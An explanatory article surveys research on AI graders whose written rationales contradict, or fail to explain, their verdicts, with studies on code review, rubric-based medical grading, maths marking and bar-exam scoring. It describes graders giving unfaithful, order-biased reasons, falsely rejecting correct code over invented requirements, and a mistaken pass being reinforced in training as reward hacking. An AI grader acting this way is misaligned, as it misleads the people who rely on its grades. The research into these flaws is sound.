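# When an AI grader's reasoning and its verdict disagree

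## What an AI grader writes and what it decides

An AI grader is a language model that assesses another model's output. Researchers also call it an LLM (large language model) judge, or a reward model when its grades are used to train another model. Many graders return both a verdict, which is a score, a yes or no, or a choice between two answers, and a rationale, which is a passage of reasons given with the verdict. Software normally collects the verdict and leaves the rationale in a log, where a person or a second model may not read it, so a mismatch between the two can go unnoticed for a long time.

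Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) did the first systematic study of AI grading in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Simple programs can't grade open-ended answers, such as a travel post about Hawaii, and human graders are slow and expensive. To test GPT-4 as a grader, the researchers wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, and compared GPT-4's choices between pairs of answers with those of 58 people, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the people 85% of the time, compared with 81% agreement among the people themselves.

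Zheng and colleagues counted the written reasons as an advantage because they make a grade interpretable. But the 85% figure covers only the choices, and the evidence on the reasons is more limited. When someone's vote differed from GPT-4's, the team showed that person GPT-4's judgment, and people called it reasonable in 75% of cases. This shows that people often found the judgments persuasive, which is weaker than showing that the judgments were correct.

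### Where graders work

Benchmarks are still the most familiar use of AI graders. In HealthBench, for example, a grader marks each model's replies in 5,000 health conversations against criteria that doctors wrote. Researchers also use this method to check systems already in public use. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used GPT-4.1 and HealthBench's grading prompt to mark 3,474 of the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. Each of the 41,180 criteria took a separate request, which produced more explanations than most research teams could read.

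A grader can also pick the best of several answers. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model write between 4 and 40 answers to each question and let a grader choose one. A separate, stronger grader then scored the chosen answer. The average gain over a single unselected answer grew from 7.8 points with 4 answers to 17.2 with 40.

AI graders have their widest influence when they are used to train other models. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, produces answers. Each answer receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward kinds of answer more likely. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) classifies methods by the source of the reward, which may be human preferences (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF),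 an AI's judgments (RLAIF), or a mechanical check such as comparing a sum with the known answer (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR). AI graders have spread in areas such as medical advice and essay writing because no such mechanical check exists there. They are also cheap. In a small demonstration in *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for this kind of grading, 50 steps of training cost about $12 in grader fees.

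### Forms of verdict

Zheng and colleagues used two forms of verdict that remain common. In single-answer grading, the grader scores one answer from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it sees two answers and names the better one or declares a tie. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared the two forms by having graders score each answer twice, averaging the scores, and checking whether the same grader preferred the higher-scoring answer head to head. Often it did not, although the leading models were more consistent.

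Much recent work instead uses a rubric, a list of criteria written for one question. The grader marks each item true or false. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 items per question from a reference answer and label each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall (something the answer should avoid).

Rubric items make it much easier to compare a verdict with its rationale. If an item requires a warning and, according to the rationale, there was none, the only consistent verdict is "false". It is harder to say which reasons contradict a 7 out of 10. When Zhang and colleagues had a second model, an auditor, check rationales against verdicts, they had to tell it to allow small, reasonable variation in numerical scores.

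### Graders with and without reasons

Some graders give no reasons at all. A scalar reward model, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it, is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of a text into one number. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which people preferred one, using a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model:

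$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any difference between them into a probability between 0 and 1. Training pushes the preferred answer's score above the other's. Such a model may well respond to the wrong features of an answer, but it writes no reasons that anyone could compare with its score.

A prompted judge is an ordinary language model with grading instructions. Whether it writes reasons depends on the instructions. *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for graders, includes one prompted judge that only names its preferred answer and another that writes its own answer first, analyses both candidates and then decides. Developers train a generative reward model specifically to write an assessment and then a verdict. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) traces these models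 back to the prompted judge. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey, also describes hybrid "semi-scalar" models with one output for a number and another for a critique.

Writing reasons seems to help with comparisons. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a scalar and a generative reward model from the same small Llama model on the same preference data. The generative one was clearly better at identifying which of two answers people preferred. Most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers turned its output into a reward for training a policy. They attribute this to a mismatch between a model built to compare answers and an algorithm that requires a number for each answer.

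### One judgment, step by step

In an invented example, a man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen for back pain. The chatbot replies that ibuprofen works well for back pain, that he should take it with food and stay active, and that he should see a doctor if the pain lasts more than two weeks. It doesn't mention that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people on warfarin, which is what he most needs to know. The rubric has three items: the bleeding warning (weight 5), the advice to see a doctor if the pain persists (weight 3) and the advice to stay active (weight 2).

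For each item, the grader receives the conversation, the text of that item and a page of instructions. Under the HealthBench prompt, which Zhang and colleagues used as their standard setting, the grader must return a short record containing an "explanation" followed by "criteria_met", which must be true or false. If an item has several parts, the reply must satisfy all of them. For the bleeding warning, the grader should explain that the reply recommends ibuprofen without mentioning bleeding, and then give "false".

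A language model writes a word or part of a word at a time, and all the earlier text influences what it writes next. An explanation written before the verdict can therefore influence the verdict, but the process doesn't guarantee that the verdict will follow logically from the explanation.

A program then reads the record and extracts the true or false verdict. It checks only the format, so a record passes even if its explanation argues for "false" and its verdict is "true". For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, the program asks the grader again up to ten times if it cannot read a record, and after that treats the judgment as missing.

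If the grades are for training, the program adds them up. In the version Zhang and colleagues give, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of item $k$ and $z_k$ is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". Pitfalls can carry negative weights, which is why the denominator counts only the positive ones. The explanation appears nowhere in the sum. With correct verdicts, the ibuprofen reply earns (3 + 2)/10, or 0.5. With a mistaken "true" on the warning it earns 1.0, full marks.

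That half-point mistake can do outsized damage in training. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, has the policy write a group of answers to the same question and measures how many standard deviations each reward is from the group's average. Suppose the policy writes eight replies, all without the warning, and the grader wrongly passes one of them. Seven earn 0.5 and one earns 1.0, so the average is 0.5625. The wrongly passed reply is about 2.6 standard deviations above the average and the rest are about 0.4 below it, so the algorithm makes the policy more likely to write that reply, even though it is no safer than the others. This example fits the description in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) of the summed verdicts as a proxy objective.

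Before replying, many current models generate a long stretch of working that developers call thinking or reasoning and often hide or show only in summary. A grader of this kind produces hidden reasoning, then the rationale (here, only the visible reasons), then the verdict. The hidden reasoning may have settled the verdict before the rationale begins, which would make the rationale a write-up after the fact even though it appears before the verdict. Zhang and colleagues avoided this complication in their draft-selection experiments by switching thinking mode off. With thinking on, an auditor who reads only the rationale sees just part of the text that led to the verdict.

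### Four different failures

The chatbot's reply omits the bleeding warning, so the correct verdict on that item is "false". A grader can still fail in four ways.

In a **contradiction**, the grader's rationale supports the opposite of its verdict. For example, the grader writes that the reply never mentions bleeding, and then outputs "true". Anyone who reads both the rationale and the verdict can catch this without knowing any medicine.

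**Spurious correctness** is a correct verdict reached for the wrong reason. For example, the grader correctly outputs "false" but explains that the reply gives no maximum daily dose, which the item did not ask for. The same reasoning would have passed a reply that stated a maximum dose but left out the warning. Catching this failure requires knowing the right reason. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) could check whether a rationale described the actual bug because its test programs contained labelled bugs.

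Whether an audit separates this failure from contradiction depends partly on the auditor's instructions. Zhang and colleagues told their auditor to reject any rationale that contradicts the verdict or fails to justify it. Under that rule, the remark about the dose would count against the grader's consistency, even though it supports "false".

A rationale is **unfaithful** when it leaves out something that influenced the verdict. Suppose a grader outputs "false" and explains, accurately, that the reply never mentions bleeding. If the same reply gets a "true" when padded with three paragraphs about posture, still without mentioning bleeding, then its length was influencing the verdict, though the rationale didn't mention length. Rereading the rationale wouldn't reveal this; someone has to change the input and run the grader again.

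Zheng and colleagues published an example in which GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan. When answer A came first, GPT-4 preferred it because it was more detailed and covered a wider range of topics. When the researchers swapped the order, it preferred B for the same two reasons. Each explanation fits its verdict, but neither mentions the order, which was the only thing that had changed. On pairs of deliberately similar answers, GPT-4 made the same choice after a swap only 65% of the time. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) describes the general problem that explanations written after an answer often draw on different parts of the input from those that determined the answer.

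A grader with **low repeat agreement** may receive exactly the same request twice and output "false" once and "true" once, perhaps with an explanation that fits the verdict each time. Models usually pick their words with some randomness, so a close call can go either way. Lambert mentions the common remedy of turning the randomness down to zero. Wang and colleagues instead asked their grader several times and took the majority verdict.

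A judgment can also be free of all four faults and still be wrong. In another example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 compared two answers, $115 and $295, to a question about the total price of 5 books at $20, 3 at $30 and 2 at $45. It correctly worked out the three amounts as $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and chose the second answer. The explanation supports the verdict, but both are wrong. The correct total is $280, which GPT-4 found when it answered the question without seeing the other answers. Zheng and colleagues suspected that those answers had misled it. Across ten such questions, each tried with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, and in 3 of 20 when the prompt included a solution it had worked out beforehand.

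### Two meanings of "self-consistency"

Papers on graders use "self-consistency" for two different properties. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the term to the field as the name of a method in which a model reasons through a problem several times and the most common answer is kept. The term then came to mean how often repeated runs agree, which is how Tiwari (2026) uses it in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* defines it as a rationale that supports its own verdict, but also refers to "self-consistency sampling", which is the 2022 method.

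A grader's repeat agreement can vary independently of whether its reasoning contradicts its verdict. A grader that writes "no warning" and outputs "true" on every run has perfect repeat agreement but contradicts itself every time. Another grader might switch between "true" and "false" across runs but give matching reasons each time, so it has poor repeat agreement and never contradicts itself. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured the two separately, using five identical calls per item for repeat agreement and an auditor for contradiction. The terms "repeat agreement" and "contradiction" are clearer than "self-consistency" and can replace it.

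Giving the same score on repeated runs is also weak evidence that a grader is right. Tiwari had two small models score 300 answers three times each, on a scale from 0 to 100. One model gave the identical score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and the other did so for 92.3%. Yet their scores correlated with the average human score at only 0.275 and 0.340, where 1 is perfect. The nine human raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.967 on average, so disagreement among them cannot explain the models' low correlations.

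## Verdicts that contradict the reasons given for them

Contradiction is the easiest of the four failures to check for because all the evidence is in the grader's output. Researchers usually have a second model, the auditor, do the checking, and they tell it not to regrade the work. In the warfarin example, the auditor should flag "the reply never mentions bleeding" paired with "true", whatever the chatbot's reply contained. If the auditor regraded the work, researchers would be counting disagreements between two graders instead of contradictions within one grader's output.

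Auditors' instructions differ in ways that change how many contradictions they find. For *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Haolin Jin and Huaming Chen gave GPT-4o only the verdict and the rationale, and had it label each pair consistent, contradiction or unclear. GPT-4o also noted the direction of any contradiction, and gave a confidence score and a short piece of supporting text so that a person could check individual cases. Zhang and colleagues allowed only two labels, and their auditor also saw the rubric item and the answer under review. The auditor needs the item because an explanation supports "true" only if it covers every required part, whereas one missing part is enough to support "false". But an auditor that can see the answer may start regrading it, which the instructions for auditing numerical scores explicitly warn against.

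A stricter design hides the verdict from the auditor so that it can't sway the audit. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses this design with models that answer questions about images. The auditor reads only the question and the rationale, then infers which answer the rationale leads to. If that answer differs from the model's actual answer, the mismatch counts against the rationale.

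### Counting contradictions in code review

Jin and Chen asked five models to review short Python functions without running them. The 737 programming tasks came from three public benchmarks: 164 from HumanEval, 533 from MBPP and 40 from QuixBugs. Each task had a written requirement, a correct program and a buggy one, so a grader that passed everything would be right half the time. A grader could err by rejecting a correct program (a false rejection) or passing a buggy one (a false acceptance).

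Each model was given three prompts. The verdict-only prompt called for a YES or NO verdict on whether the code met the requirement. The explanation prompt also called for a brief explanation after the verdict. The fix prompt called for a verdict and, if it was NO, an explanation and a corrected program. GPT-4o audited both sets of explanations.

Jin and Chen count "inconsistent" rationales, a category that combines contradictions with unclear cases. Dividing these counts by the number of verdicts gives rates. Each task has two verdicts, so the totals are 328 for HumanEval, 1,066 for MBPP and 80 for QuixBugs. The exception is GPT-4o on MBPP, where the total is 1,026, because its 184 false rejections match the reported 35.9% only if it reviewed 513 tasks.

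| Grader and benchmark | Explanation prompt | Fix prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HumanEval | 11 (3.4%) | 17 (5.2%) |
| GPT-4o, MBPP | 10 (1.0%) | 17 (1.7%) |
| GPT-4o, QuixBugs | 3 (3.8%) | 5 (6.3%) |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, MBPP | 60 (5.6%) | 89 (8.3%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, HumanEval | 44 (13.4%) | 23 (7.0%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, MBPP | 141 (13.2%) | 97 (9.1%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, QuixBugs | 0 (0%) | 8 (10.0%) |
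| Llama 3.1 8B, QuixBugs | 4 (5.0%) | 16 (20.0%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B, QuixBugs | 2 (2.5%) | 18 (22.5%) |

Asking for a fix seems to have made GPT-4o and Claude less consistent and Gemini more consistent, at least on the two larger benchmarks. The Gemini result is uncertain, though, because the fix prompt requested an explanation only after a NO, and Jin and Chen don't report how the auditor handled acceptances without one. Gemini rejected 703 programs on MBPP under that prompt. If only those verdicts had rationales, its inconsistency rate was 13.8%, which is no improvement on the 13.2% without the request for a fix. On the same assumption, Claude's rate was 10.6%.

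Unclear rationales also need to be counted separately from contradictory ones, because a vague explanation is a much milder fault than one that argues for the opposite verdict. Over both prompts and all three benchmarks, GPT-4o had 63 inconsistent rationales, of which 61 were contradictions. Gemini had 313, of which only 147 were contradictions. Gemini's overall rate of inconsistency was almost five times GPT-4o's (10.6% against 2.2%), but its rate of contradictions was a little over twice as high.

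### Which way the contradictions go

A contradiction can be a rejection with approving reasons or an acceptance with fault-finding reasons. Jin and Chen found that 93% of GPT-4o's contradictions were of the first kind, while 88% of Gemini's were of the second, as were 73% of Llama's and 72% of Mistral's. Claude's were more evenly split.

These percentages can mislead because the models also differed in how often they rejected anything. About 88% of GPT-4o's verdicts were rejections, so if its contradictions had fallen on verdicts at random, about 88% of them would have been rejections too. We can use the study's error rates to estimate how many verdicts of each kind every model gave, then express the contradictions as a share of each kind. The table covers the four models with a clear lean toward one verdict.

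| Grader | Contradictions (share of all verdicts) | Rejections with approving reasons (share of rejections) | Acceptances with fault-finding reasons (share of acceptances) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61 (2.1%) | 57 (2%) | 4 (1%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 147 (5.0%) | 18 (1%) | 129 (12%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 (3.3%) | 26 (1%) | 72 (33%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 158 (5.4%) | 44 (2%) | 114 (15%) |

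GPT-4o had only a slight lean, while the other three had a very large one. Llama rarely accepted a program, and when it did, its explanation contradicted the acceptance about a third of the time. In an automated pipeline, this is more worrying than a rejection whose explanation supports acceptance, because the pipeline accepts the program even though the explanation describes a fault in it, real or imagined.

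One likely cause is that all three prompts put the verdict first, so the model has already answered YES by the time its explanation turns up a problem. The fix prompt may also have added some contradictions. A model that answers YES and then fills in a step that begins "If your answer was NO" has nearly contradicted itself, which might explain the jumps for Llama and Mistral on QuixBugs.

A grader that gives its reasons first can still contradict them. In *R1-Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a generative reward model that compares two answers to a question about an image. The model had to reason first and then output 1 or 2 to pick the better answer. During training, the team frequently saw reasoning that concluded answer 2 was better, followed by a "1". They trace this to the reward, which depended on the final choice and ignored the reasoning.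 When the "1" was correct, training reinforced the whole output, including the contradiction.

Their remedy was to have a small model check whether the reasoning and the choice agreed, and to build its answer into the reward:

$$\text{reward} = R\,(1 + 0.5\,C) + 0.5\,F$$

Here $R$ is 1 if the choice is correct, $C$ is 1 if the reasoning supports that choice, and $F$ is 1 if the output has the right format. With the right format, a correct and consistent judgment scores 2 and a correct but contradictory one scores 1.5. A wrong judgment scores 0.5 whether or not it is consistent, because $C$ is multiplied by $R$. The paper describes the contradictions as frequent but gives no rate.

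### Asking for an explanation changes the verdict

Jin and Chen also found that the prompts changed the verdicts themselves. The table shows how often each model rejected correct HumanEval programs.

| Grader | Verdict-only prompt | Explanation prompt | Fix prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
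| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |

GPT-4o rejected more than twice as many correct programs when it had to explain its verdict, and even more when it also had to supply a fix. It stopped accepting buggy programs, but it had accepted only 4 of 164 before. Its overall accuracy on HumanEval fell from 86% with the verdict-only prompt to 63% with the fix prompt. On MBPP, its false rejection rate rose from 35.9% with the verdict-only prompt to 74.1% with an explanation and 87.9% with a fix as well.

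The model gave its verdict before writing the explanation, so the explanation can't have caused this. But the request for an explanation was already in the prompt and could have influenced the verdict. Jin and Chen interpret the change as a shift towards caution. They also accept that a longer prompt may imply a different standard of review, for example that best practice counts as well as the requirement. The fix prompt's wording could also have contributed, because it gives the reviewer something to do only after a NO.

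Not every model showed the effect. When asked only to explain, Gemini barely changed on HumanEval and Mistral became more lenient. Some of the smaller differences may be noise. When Jin and Chen used the fix prompt again in a later experiment, Claude's false rejection rate on HumanEval was 46.0% instead of 36.0%, and Gemini's was 25.0% instead of 34.1%. Claude's rise of about 8 points under the explanation prompt is smaller than either of those differences, but the rises of about 30 points for GPT-4o and Llama are much larger.

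A team that adds an explanation field to a verdict-only grader to check it for contradictions might end up auditing a grader that behaves differently from the one it was using.

### Wrong verdicts with matching reasons

The auditor found no contradiction in most of the false rejections. Under the fix prompt, GPT-4o rejected 451 of the 513 correct MBPP programs, but the auditor flagged only 17 rationales as inconsistent among all of GPT-4o's MBPP verdicts. At least 434 of the false rejections were therefore not flagged.

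Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 false rejections by the main reason given. In 48% the model claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would make it fail. In another 14% it invented a requirement, in 13% it alleged a mistake at a boundary (such as using "less than" where "less than or equal to" belonged), and in 12% it misread the requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare. An auditor told to check only whether the reasons match the verdict would approve any of these rejections that was clearly explained.

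The study also examined the explanations attached to correct rejections. The buggy programs were labeled by type of bug (six categories, such as missing logic or a wrong value) and by symptom (such as incorrect output or a crash), and GPT-4o compared each explanation with these labels. Under the fix prompt, explanations matched the symptom in 91% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, but matched the type of bug in only 38% (Gemini on QuixBugs) to 75% (Claude on MBPP). Explanations matched the type most often when the bug was missing logic (81%). When the program contained superfluous logic, 55% of explanations named the wrong type.

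Both sets of figures are somewhat unreliable. The symptom categories are so broad that almost any explanation of a rejection will mention incorrect output, so a match is easy to get. The bug types can make a match too hard to get, as one of Jin and Chen's examples shows. A function that counts the digits in a number should loop until the number reaches 0, but the buggy version loops until it reaches 12. The model's explanation identified that condition and included the correction that the loop should continue to 0. A programmer could have used it to fix the bug in seconds, but it counted as a mismatch because the model called the fault missing logic and the label was "value misuse".

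### Running the proposed fix

Rereading the explanations would not expose most of the false rejections, so Jin and Chen tried running the code. A rejection under the fix prompt comes with a corrected program, and if the original was faulty, the two versions should behave differently. Their filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the requirement.

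If both versions pass and give the same outputs, the fix was unnecessary and the filter changes the verdict to YES. It does the same when the original passes and the "corrected" version fails. When the original fails and the correction passes, the rejection stands. If both fail, the extra tests may have been too strict, so the filter goes back to the benchmark's tests and shows the grader the failed tests, letting it judge again up to twice. If the result is still unclear, the filter keeps the original verdict.

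Averaged over the five models, false rejections dropped from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. False acceptances rose by at most 2.5 percentage points, mostly because some buggy programs pass a thin set of tests.

The improvement is large, but the filter has access to the benchmark's own tests, and the study was meant to be about reviewing code without tests. A team that already has good tests could run the original program on them instead. A fairer trial would use only the tests that GPT-4o wrote. Checking the reasons against the program's behavior is still useful for grading, because it can catch a rejection whose reasons are consistent but false.

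### How far to trust the auditor

The contradiction rates depend on GPT-4o having labelled some 14,000 rationales correctly, and Jin and Chen don't describe any human check of its labels. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged just 2% of consistent pairs of rationale and verdict, that would produce about 57 false alarms among its own 2,868 verdicts, almost as many as the 61 contradictions reported. Most of the false alarms would fall on rejections, as the reported contradictions do, because most of GPT-4o's verdicts were rejections. The same error rate couldn't explain why a third of Llama's acceptances were flagged. GPT-4o's contradiction rate was also the lowest of the four in the table, and it may have been more likely to miss contradictions in its own explanations.

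Auditors are not perfectly consistent either. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), a model auditor checked 200 pieces of reasoning twice for false premises, and its two answers differed in 16 cases (8%). Spotting a false premise takes knowledge of the subject, so an auditor that only compares a rationale with a verdict may well be more consistent.

Some evidence suggests that model auditors miss contradictions that people would see. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* had five people repeat the auditor's blind task of guessing the model's answer from its rationale, on 50 rationales each. The auditor guessed the model's real answer 94.3% of the time, and the people did so 86.2% of the time across all 250 rationales. This means that about 6% of the rationales pointed to a different answer by the auditor's reading, compared with about 14% by the human reading. Some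 of that gap is probably human error, since only one person read each rationale. But a model may also read another model's prose too charitably, filling in steps that a person would find missing.

How an auditor treats vague reasons matters about as much as which auditor is used. Zhang and colleagues told their auditor to mark an explanation inconsistent if it was too vague to support the verdict. This is sensible for a team that wants usable explanations, but it means that their consistency scores can't be converted into contradiction rates. In the code-review study, Gemini's figures for the two measures differ by a factor of two.

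### Newer graders and other subjects

None of the five models in the code-review study is among the strongest available now, and there is little evidence on newer ones. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) includes two contradictions by GPT-5-mini, which was running at low or minimal reasoning effort and had to decide whether a grader had assessed a draft correctly. In the first, its rationale correctly concluded that the grader had found an error where there was none, but its verdict was that the grader was correct. In the second, its rationale wrongly dismissed the grader's criticism, but its verdict was again that the grader was correct, which was true this time. The researchers did not measure how often such contradictions occurred.

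*CORA* (2026) measured how often reasoning and answers disagree in a related task, answering questions about images. GPT-5 compared a model's reasoning with its answers and flagged 8.8% of responses as inconsistent in one version of the model and 6.5% in another. Both versions had been trained with a reward for consistency, so the training had not eliminated the problem. The rate for a model that grades, rather than answers questions, might be higher or lower.

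Zhang and colleagues measured how often graders' explanations supported their verdicts on rubric items in medicine and science, but they used the combined measure, which also includes vagueness. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) compared graders' reasons for calling a medical answer incomplete with clinicians' reasons. This tests whether the graders' reasons are right, not whether they fit the grader's own verdict.

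A search found no contradiction rates for safety classification or essay scoring. *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* (2026) found that models labeling combinations of images and text as harmful or benign sometimes gave unsupported reasons for correct "harmful" labels. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) audits essay grading across 110,571 grading calls, but it concentrates on how severe the scores are, how well they repeat, and whether a good impression on one criterion influences the scores on others. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) compares the reasons models give for essay scores with the reasons human raters gave. Measuring a contradiction rate for essays would also require a rule for how far a score can differ from its explanation before the two conflict, which a YES or NO about a Python function doesn't require.

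## Turning reasons into a score

When a grader has to say whether a program works, its reasons nearly settle the verdict, because one real bug means NO. A grader giving a mark out of 14 must also decide how many points to deduct for each fault, so it can find the right faults and still give the wrong score. The low contradiction rates in code review therefore don't indicate how often a numerical score fits its reasons.

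### The right error and the wrong score

*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI graders on real high-school mathematics exams. The test used 224 handwritten student answers, 16 for each of 14 problems on topics such as trigonometry and sequences, all converted to text. Each grader received the problem, the student's work and a reference solution with a marking scheme for each step. It was told to check the steps against the scheme, separate correct from incorrect reasoning, and only then give a total. The table compares those totals with an expert's.

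| Grader | Same score as the expert | Off by 2 points or more | Off by 5 points or more | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% | 1.8% | 2.67 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% | 2.2% | 2.96 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 7.6% | 5.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% | 11.2% | 7.57 |

A second person re-marked 50 of the answers without seeing the first scores. The two people gave the same score 82% of the time and never differed by 2 points or more, so the mean squared error between their scores was 0.18. The scheme was evidently clear enough for people who know how such exams are marked.

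Some of the graders' errors came after they had correctly identified the student's mistake. One problem asked students to simplify a trigonometric function, find some of its properties and prove an inequality about it. A student replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x, when it equals sin 2x, and did the rest of the work on the wrong function. Gemini 3 Pro found the mistake and called it a major error, but scored the answer 11 out of 14, while the expert scored it 2. Gemini had applied "error carried forward", a common convention that gives students marks for later steps if they reason correctly from an earlier mistake. The expert treated the mistake as invalidating those steps.

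In another case, a student found the right value for an unknown by checking the first few terms of a sequence, but didn't prove that the pattern continued. The student later left a term out of a sum. Gemini described both faults and took off 1 point for the missing proof and 3 for the faulty sum. This left 10 out of 14, while the expert gave 5.

In the first case, an auditor comparing Gemini's rationale with its score would probably find no contradiction. The rationale describes a serious error, cites a rule that softens the penalty, and ends in a score that fits the rule. But the expert was using a different rule, and only someone who knows the intended penalty could tell that 11 is too high.

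Mao and colleagues chose these two cases as illustrations and don't report how often the problem occurs. They do sort the 64 Gemini scores that were off by 2 points or more by cause, using labels that a model proposed and experts corrected. The disagreement was about how heavily to penalise a mistake in 26 cases (41%), gaps in the student's logic in 20 (31%), and skipped steps or non-standard presentation in 18 (28%). These categories don't record whether Gemini's reasoning identified the fault. For example, the student with the unproved pattern is in the logic category even though Gemini's reasoning identified the gap.

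An extra verification step should help if graders are mostly overlooking errors, but it raised the share of Gemini's scores that were off by 2 or more from 28.7% to 34.8%. With so few answers, some of that rise may be chance. The result fits the idea that deciding how many points to deduct for errors is harder than finding them. Other evidence fits it less well. When the researchers supplied two marked answers to the same problem, which should have shown the grader how many points to deduct for each fault, Qwen and Gemini still matched the expert less than 40% of the time.

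Mao and colleagues favour a different explanation, that students reason in ways unfamiliar to the models. They had language models write 224 solutions to the same problems in the role of students, and human experts marked those too. Gemini matched the experts on 67.6% of the model-written solutions and was off by 2 or more on 12.8%. All four graders did better on this set, though DeepSeek barely improved. Untidy presentation seems to explain little of the difference. When the researchers rewrote 72 badly graded student answers in a standard format, 89% of the scores were still off by 2 or more.

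The lower error rates are probably more relevant to people who use AI graders on the work of other AI models. But most of the models that wrote those solutions were small, and a grader that is off by 2 points on one solution in eight is still a noisy source of reward.

### People disagree about the price too

For human graders too, a list of faults determines a score only if a rule connects the two. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three trained examiners and 26 AI graders mark the same 15 essays from a mock Thai bar exam in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*. Every grader worked from the question, a model answer and the official grading regulation.

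In one question, a company had replaced its directors and registered the change, but the official gazette had not yet published it. The former directors ordered 20 refrigerators in the company's name and kept them. The company must pay, because Section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code protects a supplier who acted in good faith. One candidate reached the right conclusion without citing that section. The three examiners scored this answer 1, 7 and 8 out of 10.

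The regulation bases the score on the quality of the reasoning. When the conclusion is correct, "unusable" reasoning earns 0 to 1, "somewhat acceptable" 2 to 5, "acceptable" 5 to 6, "good" 7 to 8 and "very good" 9 to 10. The regulation has no rule for which label fits an answer that omits the decisive section. The first examiner considered the omission decisive and gave minimal credit. The second noted that the section was implicit but not named, and scored the answer in the upper range. The third also scored it in the upper range. Each score is defensible under the regulation.

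Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro also mentioned the missing citation, but they called the reasoning acceptable and gave 5.5, 6 and 5.5. On a second essay, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro both noted that the candidate had not made the Section 1023/1 exception explicit, but Gemini gave 5.5 and GPT-5.4 Pro gave 7. Claude also gave 7, but its justification credited the candidate with relying on Section 1023/1. Akarajaradwong and colleagues describe all the graders as identifying the same omission and disagreeing only about its category. That holds for the first essay, but the AI graders seem to have also disagreed about the content of the second.

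Three essays with this kind of gap account for most of the disagreement between the examiners. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.36 across all 15 essays and 0.73 without those three. The sample is small and the split is due to one strict examiner, but the result suggests that the examiners agreed fairly well wherever the regulation specified what a fault was worth.

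The AI graders agreed with one another more closely. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro had an alpha of 0.77 on the 15 essays, which fell to 0.57 when the researchers withheld the regulation and to 0.47 when they withheld the model answer instead. Of all 26 graders, 22 gave the three disputed essays an average of 5 or more. Only GPT-5.4 Nano, with an average of 2.33, came close to the strict examiner. The graders seem to share a default penalty for a missing citation. Their agreement doesn't make that penalty right, and a team that saw only their scores wouldn't learn that a qualified examiner had read the regulation differently.

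GPT-5.4 Mini's scores are harder to defend. It repeatedly wrote that a candidate's reasoning was wrong or incomplete, then labelled the answer "correct conclusion, good reasoning". It gave the three disputed essays between 7.5 and 8. The regulation's labels make the mismatch clear, because reasoning that the grader has just described as wrong can't also be good. If the grader had given only a 7.5 with no label, an auditor would have had much less evidence of the mismatch.

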